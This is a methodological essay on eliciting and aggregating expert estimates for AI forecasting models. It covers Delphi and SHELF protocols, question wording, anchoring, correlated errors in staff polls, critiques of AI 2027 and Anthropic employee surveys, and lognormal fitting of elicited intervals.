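| First answers | Each expert alone, with a facilitator | Each expert alone, remotely or at a workshop | Each expert alone, usually remotely |
| Exchange of views | Group discussion, preferably face to face | Graphs of everyone's answers under code names, then discussion | Summary of the group's answers, without discussion |
| Final answers | One distribution for the whole group | A second private answer from each expert | One or more further rounds of private answers |
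| How answers become one | Consensus | Averaging | Consensus or averaging, depending on the version |
| Use of reasons | Experts explain them in the discussion | Experts question each other's reasoning and evidence | Organisers collect them and usually report them with the numbers |

If a SHELF group can't reach a consensus, it describes what a rational, impartial observer would conclude after hearing the discussion. Soares and colleagues call for an experienced facilitator to run the process, while SHELF's developers think an untrained one can do a competent job by following their documents carefully.

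Delphi needs no meeting, so it suits large panels. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes how MIT FutureTech used it with 272 experts, who rated the risks anonymously in three rounds. Definitions of consensus vary. For single numbers, Soares and colleagues found thresholds from 51% to 80% agreement. A version from the European Food Safety Authority avoids having to define consensus by stopping after a fixed number of rounds and averaging the answers.

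The main argument for consensus is that experts who each know little can learn from one another. Soares and colleagues suggest consensus for rare diseases, where evidence is scarce. They consider it less suitable for deciding what to research next, because agreement can make the final distribution too narrow. AI forecasters have little evidence and also need to know which input is worth researching further. IDEA is a reasonable compromise for them, since the experts share what they know but may go on disagreeing. Hemming and colleagues also cite evidence that adding a discussion to the usual Delphi rounds improves accuracy.

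There is less agreement about when to show the experts background evidence. The Decision Support Unit of NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service, adapts SHELF in its *TSD 26* and gives experts a dossier to support their judgements. Hemming and colleagues prefer to withhold such material until after the first round, because people tend to stay close to any number they have just read. The drawback is that experts who don't already know the evidence then give a poorly informed first answer, which they have to be willing to abandon.

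### Asking for a value or for a probability

An interviewer can fix a probability and ask for the corresponding value, with a question such as "What length do you think the true K-performance has a 10% chance of falling below?" The interviewer can also fix a value and ask for the probability, with a question such as "How likely is K-performance to be below 5,600 tokens?" Both questions concern the same distribution, so an expert with perfectly consistent beliefs would give matching answers.

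A British government guide, *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data*, covers two techniques in which the expert chooses the values and two in which the interviewer does. In the bisection method, the expert names a value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below, then divides each half in the same way. In the tertile method, the expert names two values that divide the range into three equally likely parts. In the probability method, the interviewer names the values and the expert supplies the chances. In trial roulette, the expert spreads a stack of chips over ranges set by the interviewer, and with 20 chips, each stands for 5%.

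Soares and colleagues say that people with little statistical training may find it easier to give the chance that the answer falls in a stated range, and they advise against the other format when there is no time for training. But the interviewer then has to choose the ranges, which gives experts a hint about where a sensible answer should lie. If the highest range on the roulette board ends at 100,000 tokens, an expert with a million in mind has to object to the ranges before placing any chips.

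A careful interviewer can collect the distribution in one format and check it in the other. SHELF's software fits a curve to a few of the expert's answers, then shows the expert the percentiles that the curve implies. Epoch's curve gives a 24% chance that the requirement is below one average paper. A colleague who thought the chance was 50% would notice the mismatch immediately on seeing that figure.

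### What wording did to the surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks, but only by 2116 for occupations.

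That is hard to make sense of. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should already be able to do every job, or be very close to it. The time society needs to adopt the machines can't explain the difference, because both definitions included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption".

Grace and colleagues do not know why the two questions drew different answers, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then thought of a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may have imagined physical work only when they read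 about occupations, and some may have had adoption in mind despite the instruction to disregard it. That misreading is easy to make. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment.

A separate experiment in the same survey compared the two question formats. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to reach a probability of 10%, 50% and 90% (fixed probabilities). The other half estimated its probability within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years (fixed years). For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years.

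This effect can't explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because Grace and colleagues used both formats for both questions and gave them equal weight. The 2047 date averages the two formats. Fixed probabilities alone would have given about 2040, and fixed years alone about 2057. Nobody knows which format is more accurate.

AI Impacts published the newest edition in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, although the respondents had answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the new dates:

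| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The gap has shrunk from 104 years to 56 only because both dates have moved closer to the present. In each survey, the wait for every occupation was about four times as long as the wait for every task. The wording seems to multiply the wait, and two years of rapid progress in AI did not weaken this effect. The latest figures come from only 10% of the people invited. Portfolio reports that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

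Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team tested draft questions by having people think aloud as they answered, but that it keeps several wordings because the answers still depend on them. A survey with thousands of respondents can assign wordings at random and measure how much the answers differ. A model builder with five colleagues has too few people for that, but can ask each colleague both versions and request an explanation if the answers conflict.

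### Anchors and narrow ranges

Anchoring is the tendency to start from one number and adjust it too little. The number may come from the question, from background reading or, as with Morgan's colleague on the drive to the airport, from the expert's own first thought. If Epoch's staff saw the length of an average paper before they answered, that length may have become their anchor.

Interviewers ask for the extremes before the middle because an expert who has just named 20,000 tokens as a best guess tends to build a range around it by adding and subtracting a little. Asked first for the lowest plausible value, the same expert has to imagine that the requirement is low and look for evidence of it. Hemming and colleagues use the word "plausible" deliberately, since people asked for the lowest possible value may give a useless answer such as zero.

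In IDEA's four-step format, the expert gives a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and the probability that the true value lies within the range. Hemming and colleagues report that experts were less overconfident when they stated this probability themselves and an analyst adjusted the range afterwards. Experts probably find it easier to judge a range they have just given than to produce one that fits a prescribed 80%.

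Suppose a colleague gives 4,000 and 60,000 tokens as the plausible limits for K-performance, with a best guess of 20,000. When asked how likely the true value is to fall outside these limits, he says 40%, so they form a 60% interval. A modeller who entered them as an 80% interval without asking would make the colleague seem much more certain than he is.

Hemming and colleagues widen such a range in proportion. With best guess B, lowest value L, highest value U, stated confidence C and desired confidence S, the new limits are:

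lower = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper = B + (U − B) × S/C

Going from 60% to 80% confidence multiplies each side of the range by 1.33. The upper limit becomes about 73,000 tokens, but the lower one becomes −1,333, which is impossible. Hemming and colleagues cut off impossible values, and they use the formula mainly to draw comparable graphs for the discussion, after which the experts can correct their ranges. For a quantity that may span several factors of ten, widening the range on a logarithmic scale makes more sense. The same factor of 1.33 then gives about 2,300 to 87,000 tokens. The Direct Approach raises K to the power of 6.5, so the original range corresponds to 7.6 orders of magnitude in computing and the wider one to 10.2.

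### A small panel with a published record

METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025. They questioned 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, whom they called experts, and 10 superforecasters. They mainly asked whether AI systems that do AI research would greatly speed up progress.

The organisers measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing, as Epoch's model does. The participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. To compare models of very different ability, the organisers imagined a panel of specialists who would judge the models' economic value. Even with these definitions, some participants appeared to understand the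 terms differently, which nobody would have noticed without their written reasons.

The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. The organisers then asked what the participants would believe if AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%. The summary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the superforecasters' rise but omits that the experts' median hardly changed.

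Conditional questions like this one show which evidence would reduce disagreement. Success on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would have changed few minds, because many participants already expected AI to beat humans on it by 2027. The answers also allow a consistency check. Someone who gives 8% overall and 18% if AI succeeds at the month-long projects can't consistently consider that success more than about 44% likely, because 44% of 18% is already about 8%.

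The two groups still disagreed widely about the consequences for society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probabilities for four extreme events were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap, which suggests that better estimates of the speed of AI progress would not resolve most of this disagreement.

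The panel of eight was too small to establish what AI experts in general believe. Even if the participants had been a random sample, a 93% confidence interval for the median of the wider group would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. On several questions their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so that interval could be very wide. They were also not a random sample. METR says they do not represent AI experts in general, and one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science. The pilot can show which questions divide informed people, and why.

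### A question for the slowdown factor

A model question for Epoch's slowdown factor can put these lessons together. Few people have any feeling for how a human compares with a perfect judge, so it is better to ask about something an experimenter could count. A full question based on Barnett and Besiroglu's proposed experiment might read:

> Model A is a language model trained only to predict text, using 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fifty machine-learning researchers, each with at least one published paper, act as judges. They practise for an hour on labelled examples, then read introductions to machine-learning papers one word at a time. A coin toss decides whether each introduction is by a published researcher or by Model A, and all the human ones are newer than the model's training data. A judge stops when 90% sure who wrote the text. A judge who reaches the end still unsure continues with another text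 by the same writer, and the token count carries over. We reward judges for speed and for being right nine times out of ten. The result is the average number of tokens a judge reads before stopping.
>
> 1. What is the lowest result you find plausible, and what could make it that low?
> 2. What is the highest result you find plausible, and what could make it that high?
> 3. What value is the result equally likely to fall above or below?
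> 4. How likely is the result to fall below your lowest value, and how likely is it to fall above your highest?
> 5. How likely is the result to exceed 5,600 tokens, the length of a typical paper?
> 6. What evidence did you rely on, and what would change your answers most?

The fourth item covers each side separately because an expert may fear a surprise in only one direction. The fifth reverses the format as a check, and it comes late so that 5,600 can't anchor the expert's range.

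The modeller then divides each expert's answer by 16 to get the slowdown factor, because a perfect judge who stops at 90% confidence needs about 16 tokens with Liu's figure of 0.136 for the reducible loss. This assumes that the scaling law's average loss also holds for scientific prose. Converting Epoch's default slowdown factor back into tokens gives a median of about 860 and an 80% interval from 110 to 7,000. Experts who would never have questioned a factor of 430 may well have an opinion on whether trained researchers would need 7,000 tokens, more than a whole paper, to recognise machine-written text.

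The organisers can also use the same panel to test Epoch's assumption that the factor stays constant as models grow, simply by repeating the question for a model trained with a thousand times more compute. If the assumption holds, judges should need 2.9 times as many tokens as for the smaller model. An expert who expects them to need ten times as many disagrees with Epoch's formula, whatever value the expert gives for the factor.

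## The problems of polling colleagues

A panel of outside experts takes weeks to organise, but a model builder can get answers from a few colleagues in an afternoon. Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project both got some of their inputs this way, from staff or a handful of contacts. Such people tend to have similar views and to have read the same work, and they often know what the number is for. Each of these factors distorts a poll differently, and readers can look for signs of most of the distortions.

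### People who chose to work there

People choose employers partly based on their beliefs. Someone who thinks advanced AI is many decades away has little reason to join an organisation that forecasts its arrival, so a poll of its staff will miss most of the people who would give late dates.

An intern at METR asked its employees when AI would be able to automate 95% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023. More than half gave a median date before the end of 2030, and the intern's best guess was that about 80% of the whole staff would do so. The combined forecast of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2042. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since 95% of remote jobs is a lower bar than every task. METR's staff may also be right. A builder who polls only one group can't detect selection, because it shows up when a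 different group answers the same question differently.

### Ten answers worth fewer than two

Averaging several estimates helps because the respondents' errors partly cancel. But averaging doesn't remove the errors they share, and colleagues who have read the same papers and argued over the same charts will share many.

Suppose that every respondent's error has the same variance (the average squared error) and that the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ. This is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. The average of n answers then has this variance:

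variance of one answer × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With unrelated errors, the variance would simply be that of one answer divided by n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent answers that the poll is worth:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten people whose errors correlate at 0.5, the effective sample size is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. The table covers other cases.

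| Respondents | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

However many people answer, the effective sample size never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Nobody knows ρ for AI forecasters, because estimating it requires a series of questions with known answers. A value such as 0.5 is therefore only an illustration.

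Shared errors also make a poll look more precise than it is, because they move every answer in the same direction and so don't show up as disagreement. If a builder estimated the standard error from the scatter of those ten answers, it would be 3.3 times too small. Close agreement on a question with little evidence should therefore make a reader suspicious, especially if the respondents all cite the same few documents.

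METR may have seen this happen among its own staff. In early 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI added to the value of their work, and its own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew of METR's earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR weakly favors the view that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, but it also considers that they may have overreacted or that AI may suit their work less well. If the finding explains their low estimates, one piece of research shifted the whole staff's answers in the same direction, and polling more of the same staff would not have corrected for it.

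### Seeing the draft and knowing its use

A builder often has a draft value in mind and mentions it when asking colleagues for their opinions. In the toy model with two inputs, suppose the draft value for the computing that transformative AI needs is 1,000 times today's. Without hearing this value, colleagues would have given answers from 10,000 to 1,000,000, centred on 100,000. If each of them moves halfway towards the draft value, counting in factors of ten, the answers run from about 3,200 to 32,000 and centre on 10,000. The centre is then a tenth of what it would have been, and the range has shrunk from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10. A builder can test for this influence by giving half of the colleagues no draft value, or a different one.

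Respondents who know the model can also work backwards from a date to an input. If computing doubles every year, a colleague who believes that transformative AI is 15 years away can calculate that the requirement must be about 33,000 times today's amount. The model then converts that figure back into 15 years, so the forecast repeats the opinion it was supposed to test. A model builder who suspects this can also ask each colleague for a date. If it closely matches the date implied by the colleague's input, the builder has good reason to ask what else the input is based on, although consistent beliefs would also produce a match. The tournament forecasters whose numbers went into Epoch's model had evidently not worked backwards, since their inputs implied far higher chances than they gave directly.

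Colleagues may have a stake in the result, and a single poll can't separate that motive from honest belief. They may want a forecast they have defended in public to hold up, or their employer may gain from a particular answer.

### Four researchers and a disputed speed-up

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depends partly on how much AI already speeds up AI research. Its authors had questioned four researchers at leading AI companies in late 2024. According to Eli Lifland, a co-author, the researchers estimated that AI made their whole company's research about 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast.

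A critic thought the true figure was closer to 2 and asked for details. Lifland then listed five answers he had received between November 2024 and March 2025: 1.05 to 1.1, 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2. The list probably includes a researcher whom the authors had talked to separately. The lowest answer came from someone who no longer worked at the frontier. The median is 1.2 and the mean is about 1.35, so the estimated gain is 20% or about 35%, depending on which average is used.

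The scenario's website instead gave 1.05 for December 2024 and 1.13 for April 2025. When the critic asked how 1.2 had become 1.05, Lifland wasn't sure. He thought the authors had made their own estimates mostly independently and used the survey as a check. He also thought respondents had adjusted too little for the difference between faster work and faster progress, since progress also depends on computing and data. Judging by their other answers, at least two of them had not understood that difference.

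The wording probably added to the problem. The optional question was "What is the current productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance?" Lifland believed the form's baseline was a world without any AI released after 2022, while the baseline for the website's figures also included AI from 2023.

The critic worried that a correction chosen after seeing the answers could hide a real signal. That objection is fair, and the remedy is to write down the correction in advance. Lifland did something like that for any future survey when he predicted that people outside the leading companies would report larger speed-ups and said that frontier researchers should get by far the most weight.

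The critic's own evidence had problems too. It included enthusiastic reports from a researcher and the head of an engineering company, neither of whom was chosen at random. It also included an insider's view that METR's time horizons were growing faster because AI was speeding up research. The AI 2027 timelines forecast already extended the trend in time horizons, so adding a speed-up inferred from that trend would count the same evidence twice.

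By the end of the exchange, Lifland agreed that a new survey might well give a median of 1.33. On the website's own schedule, that put the speed-up at least seven months ahead. Later evidence for early 2025 still fits the original answers better than the critic's 2. Workers METR surveyed in 2026 thought, looking back, that AI had made their work about 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, and a company's overall progress should gain less than its individual workers do.

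### Twelve opinions on research taste

The successor, the AI Futures Model, requires a value for research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run. The model treats taste as lognormally distributed among human researchers. By default, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, and the model extends the same curve to AI systems.

The authors used a survey of 12 people to check the shape of that curve. On a lognormal curve, taste grows by the same factor with every standard deviation above the median, so the growth per standard deviation should be the same from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. The median ratio of the first to the second was 1.01 when "top" meant the best of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 when it meant the best of 100. The authors told readers to take this with "a huge grain of salt".

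The size of the group matters much more once the curve goes beyond human ability. Suppose a respondent says that the best researcher has 3.7 times the median taste. Taste then grows about 1.5-fold per standard deviation if that person is the best of 1,000, and about 1.75-fold if they are the best of 100. A researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have about 45 times the median taste in the first case and about 160 times in the second. No respondent has ever met such a researcher, so surveying 1,200 people instead of 12 would not make that part of the curve more reliable.

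### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

AI companies also poll their employees and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher. Most of the company's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed the model could do the job.

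METR saw the questions and criticised them in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at zero. The survey's title named ASL-4, the safety level that Anthropic wanted to rule in or out, and the key question appeared in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Respondents therefore read what their employer expected before they answered, which can influence their answers much as a draft number does.

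Five of the 16 at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed them hard, although it read only summaries of the conversations. But selective follow-up biases the result even without pressure, because an employee who had misread the question in the reassuring direction got no such chance to reconsider. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one.

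METR still agreed that the risk from the model was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

Anthropic has also asked employees how much more productive AI makes them. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes a study of 132 engineers, 53 of whom also gave detailed interviews. The groups polled for the Opus 4.5 and 4.6 system cards had fewer than 20 members. About 130 people answered a Slack poll for Claude Mythos and reported a roughly fourfold gain. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that by October 2026, users of the company's best internal model put their gain at about twelvefold on average, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

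Employees' interests could bias these two kinds of survey in opposite directions. Employees had a motive to rate Opus 4.6 low, because a finding that it had reached the threshold would have brought stricter safety requirements. Large productivity gains make the company's product look good, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public in November 2026. There is no direct evidence that either motive changed anyone's answer.

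### Self-reports against measurement

METR's randomised trial of early 2025 is the best-known test of whether people can judge how much AI helps them. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took about 20% longer when they were allowed to use AI, according to a METR passage quoted in Feedbagel's *METR Adjusts Developer Productivity Experiment Design Due to Unreliable AI Impact Data*. Yet the developers thought AI had made them faster, and overestimated how much time it saved them by an average of 40 percentage points.

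The trial shows that skilled people can misjudge even the direction of AI tools' effect on their own daily work. But a modeller can't subtract the same error from every later self-report. The trial covered few developers, who knew their projects well, and Platformer points out that they mainly used Cursor Pro and Claude 3.5, which developers have since replaced with much better tools.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but this time it had trouble measuring the speed-up from AI. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse, so their absence probably made the measured speed-up too small. Selection can bias an experiment as badly as it can bias a poll. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. METR (2026) thinks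 developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

The survey of 349 workers suggests that self-reports may also be high because people answer a question about speed when the forecaster wants to know about value. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median reported value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the question's wording. To explain the difference, METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The apparent speed-up for the whole week is 0.9 + (0.1 × 30), or 3.9. But if the academic would never have bothered to build the website by hand, it may add very little value.

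Some respondents probably exaggerated as well. Seven claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the change.

In November 2026, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. It also treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because employees had answered them with little effort and faster individuals don't make the whole company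 faster by the same factor.

The twelvefold and twofold figures could both be right. Suppose half the time behind each advance goes into work that AI can speed up, and half into waiting for experiments to run. Doing the first half twelve times as fast would make the whole process only about 1.8 times as fast. (The two figures also have different starting points, since Anthropic's staff already used AI in 2024 and 2025.) A modeller who entered 12 as the speed-up of AI progress would make the mistake that Lifland feared in the four-person survey, on a much larger scale.

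Productivity can also be estimated from people's output instead of their impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone at least double what a researcher achieves. This inference depends on a line of code being worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

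### What colleagues can contribute

Insiders sometimes know things that outsiders can't look up. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version of its assessment, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also found that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known outside forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. An employee who can't reveal a measurement may still give a range that reflects it. Readers can't check that range, but it may be better than anything they could work out from published data.

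METR's staff did well on a question close to their own work. In late 2025 one of them asked colleagues to forecast METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the best AI system completes half the time, for the end of 2026. The highest published value was then 2 hours and 42 minutes. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% for 32 hours. Together these answers imply a median of about 22 hours. One commenter objected that this was far above the trend. Doubling every seven months would have led to about 10 hours, and every four months to about 26.

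The horizon rose quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, as 12 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had reached roughly 16 hours by May. The staff's forecasts were much closer to these figures than the seven-month trend was. But Lee also reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which includes both of the poll's thresholds, so a measurement this noisy can't settle the 32-hour question.

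The respondents had foreseen that difficulty and gave only about a 60% chance that the question would get a clear answer, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours. Some of them could also influence the outcome, since METR's staff decide which tasks to add and whether to publish a figure. Forecasters rarely have that advantage, and it doesn't carry over to questions about transformative AI.

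Even a poor poll usually improves on one author's guess. If ten colleagues' errors correlate at 0.5, the typical error of their average is still about a quarter smaller than that of a single colleague, and the poll takes only an afternoon. The gain disappears if the colleagues have all shifted their estimates towards the one in the author's draft.

A clearly labeled guess shouldn't mislead anyone, as long as the label stays with the number. *AI 2027* described its speed-up figures as rough best guesses, but the website showed them to two decimal places, and the critic read them as comparisons with no AI at all. Lifland doubted that many readers made that mistake, but even a careful reader can't tell from "1.13x" that the figure came from a handful of people who answered an optional question.

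### What a larger poll would change

More respondents reduce the part of the error that differs from person to person, so one misread unit or missing answer matters less among 200 people than among five. With enough respondents, the organisers can also test the effect of a draft number, as AI Impacts tests its wordings. METR recommended a larger sample to Anthropic, but it also asked for neutral wording and an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", because a larger sample would not have closed the old question's gap between 0% and 50%.

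A larger sample doesn't correct for an outlook or interest that all the respondents share, or stop them from working backwards from a date, and it can't restore records that nobody kept. METR had 349 usable responses to its survey, but only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and it warns that they may differ from those who ignored the invitation. For future surveys inside AI companies, it suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the value of other people's work better than those people do themselves.

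Changing who answers can also improve a poll more than adding people. The ten colleagues whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent answers, and polling more people from their organisation would never raise that above 2. Replacing five of them with five people from another organisation would raise it to 3.3, if the newcomers' errors correlate at 0.5 with one another but not with those of the remaining colleagues.

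## Turning an interval into a normal or lognormal distribution

An expert who gives a range for an input supplies two numbers. A simulation draws thousands of values, so the modeller also has to specify how probability is spread between and beyond those numbers. The modeller does this by choosing a type of curve and fitting it to both ends of the range. Much of the resulting distribution therefore comes from the modeller rather than the expert.

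### The fitting formulas

For an interval from a to b, the normal distribution has:

mean = (a + b) / 2

standard deviation = (b − a) / (2z)

Here z is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve to the upper end of the interval. It is 1.0364 for a 70% interval, 1.2816 for an 80% interval and 1.6449 for a 90% interval.

The lognormal fit applies the same steps to the natural logarithms of a and b, which gives:

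median = √(ab)

σ = ln(b/a) / (2z)

The log-spread σ is the standard deviation of the quantity's logarithm. The other two averages follow from it, the mode being the value at which the curve peaks:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

mode = median × e^(−σ²)

The first column shows the values the formulas give for Epoch AI's K-performance range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The second column shows the values if the same two numbers are the ends of a 90% interval.

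| | As an 80% interval | As a 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 21,100 | 21,100 |
| σ | 1.84 | 1.43 |
| Mean | 114,000 | 59,000 |
| Mode | 720 | 2,700 |

The lognormal's median depends only on the interval's two bounds. Its mean also depends on how much probability lies above the upper bound, so it nearly halves if the interval is assumed to cover 90% of the probability instead of 80%. With 80% coverage, about 82% of the probability lies below the mean.

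In *Determining distribution parameters from quantiles*, Cook (2010) derives these fits for any two percentiles, including pairs that are not symmetric about the median, such as the 10th and the 60th. He recommends asking experts for percentiles because most people have a feel for a mean but fewer understand variance, especially when the distribution is asymmetric.

### Intervals at the wrong level

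Trouble starts when an expert gives an interval at one level of confidence and the model expects another. The superforecasters' range for growth in AI spending, 6.4% to 11% a year, was a 90% interval, while Epoch's model takes 80% intervals. To convert it, the modeller keeps the median and shrinks the distance to each bound by 1.2816/1.6449, or 0.779. On a logarithmic scale the formula is:

new bound = median × (old bound / median)^0.779

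This gives about 6.8% to 10.4%. Shrinking the distances on the ordinary scale, as a normal curve requires, gives 6.9% to 10.5%.

The conversion is only approximate, because Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute inferred the growth rates from percentiles for spending in 2024 and 2050. A future with an unlikely spending level in 2024 may not have an unlikely level in 2050, and rescaling the bounds can't fix that.

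Skipping the conversion makes little difference for an interval as narrow as this one, but it would matter for K-performance. If Epoch's respondents had meant 2,000 to 222,000 as a 90% interval, the 80% interval would be about 3,400 to 132,000. Entering the 90% interval as if it were an 80% interval would widen the 80% interval for the computing requirement from about 16 orders of magnitude to 18, even with the slowdown factor unchanged.

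Using the wrong coverage for an interval can also make an expert look too certain. Epoch gives the 15th and 85th percentiles of its slowdown factor, 9.84 and 290, which form a 70% interval. Entering them as an 80% interval would make the lognormal's σ about a fifth too small and cut the mean from about 200 to 130.

### What two bounds leave out

An expert who gives a median as well as an interval supplies three numbers, and a normal or lognormal curve can generally match only two. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, provides an example. It lists several gaps between an AI that excels at a set of short research tasks and one that can replace a company's programmers, and measures each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Two forecasters from the forecasting company FutureSearch also estimated the gaps, and their combined answers included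 a median for each.

| Gap | FutureSearch's 80% interval (months) | Stated median | Lognormal median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling large codebases | 2.4 to 33.9 | 11 | 9.0 |
| Working without outside feedback | 1.7 to 58 | 18.3 | 9.9 |
| Managing interacting projects | 0.7 to 5.3 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Specialised skills | 0.5 to 4.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 4.5 to 36 | 13.5 | 12.7 |
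| Anything else | 2 to 58.8 | 14.7 | 10.8 |

The largest conflict is over the feedback gap, for which FutureSearch's median was 18.3 months. A lognormal curve through 1.7 and 58 months gives a two-thirds chance that the gap is smaller than that. A normal curve through the same points puts the median too high, at 29.9 months.

In all six rows, the lognormal median is lower than the stated one. The stated medians add up to 62 months and the fitted ones to 46, though the effect on the forecast date would be somewhat different because the median of the total is not the sum of the medians. Averaging the two forecasters' numbers can't explain the lower fitted medians if each forecaster had a lognormal in mind, because averaging would then leave the stated median equal to or below the fitted one. FutureSearch's forecasters apparently had less skewed beliefs than a lognormal allows.

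Lifland and Jurkovic write that they model all these gaps as lognormals, so the median is "always the geometric mean" of the bounds, √(ab). A physicist who writes as titotal examined their code and also used geometric means when plotting Lifland and Jurkovic's own inputs (*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, 2025). If FutureSearch's intervals went through the same routine, the simulation used a median of 9.9 months, and the stated median of 18.3 had no effect. The written description includes no separate routine for stated medians.

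Lifland's own medians raise no such conflict because he built his intervals around them. For large codebases, he settled on a median of 3 months and then added "a factor of 6 on each side", giving 0.5 to 18 months. But a modeller who adjusts only the bounds can shift the median by accident, which seems to have happened with his estimate for cost and speed. His first range was 0.2 to 3 years, which has a lognormal median of 9.3 months. He then widened it "a little more for good measure" to 1 to 48 months, which has a median of 6.9 months. Widening the range was meant to express more doubt, but because the lower bound moved by a larger factor than the upper one, it also cut the median by a quarter. The mean rose from about 16 months to 22.

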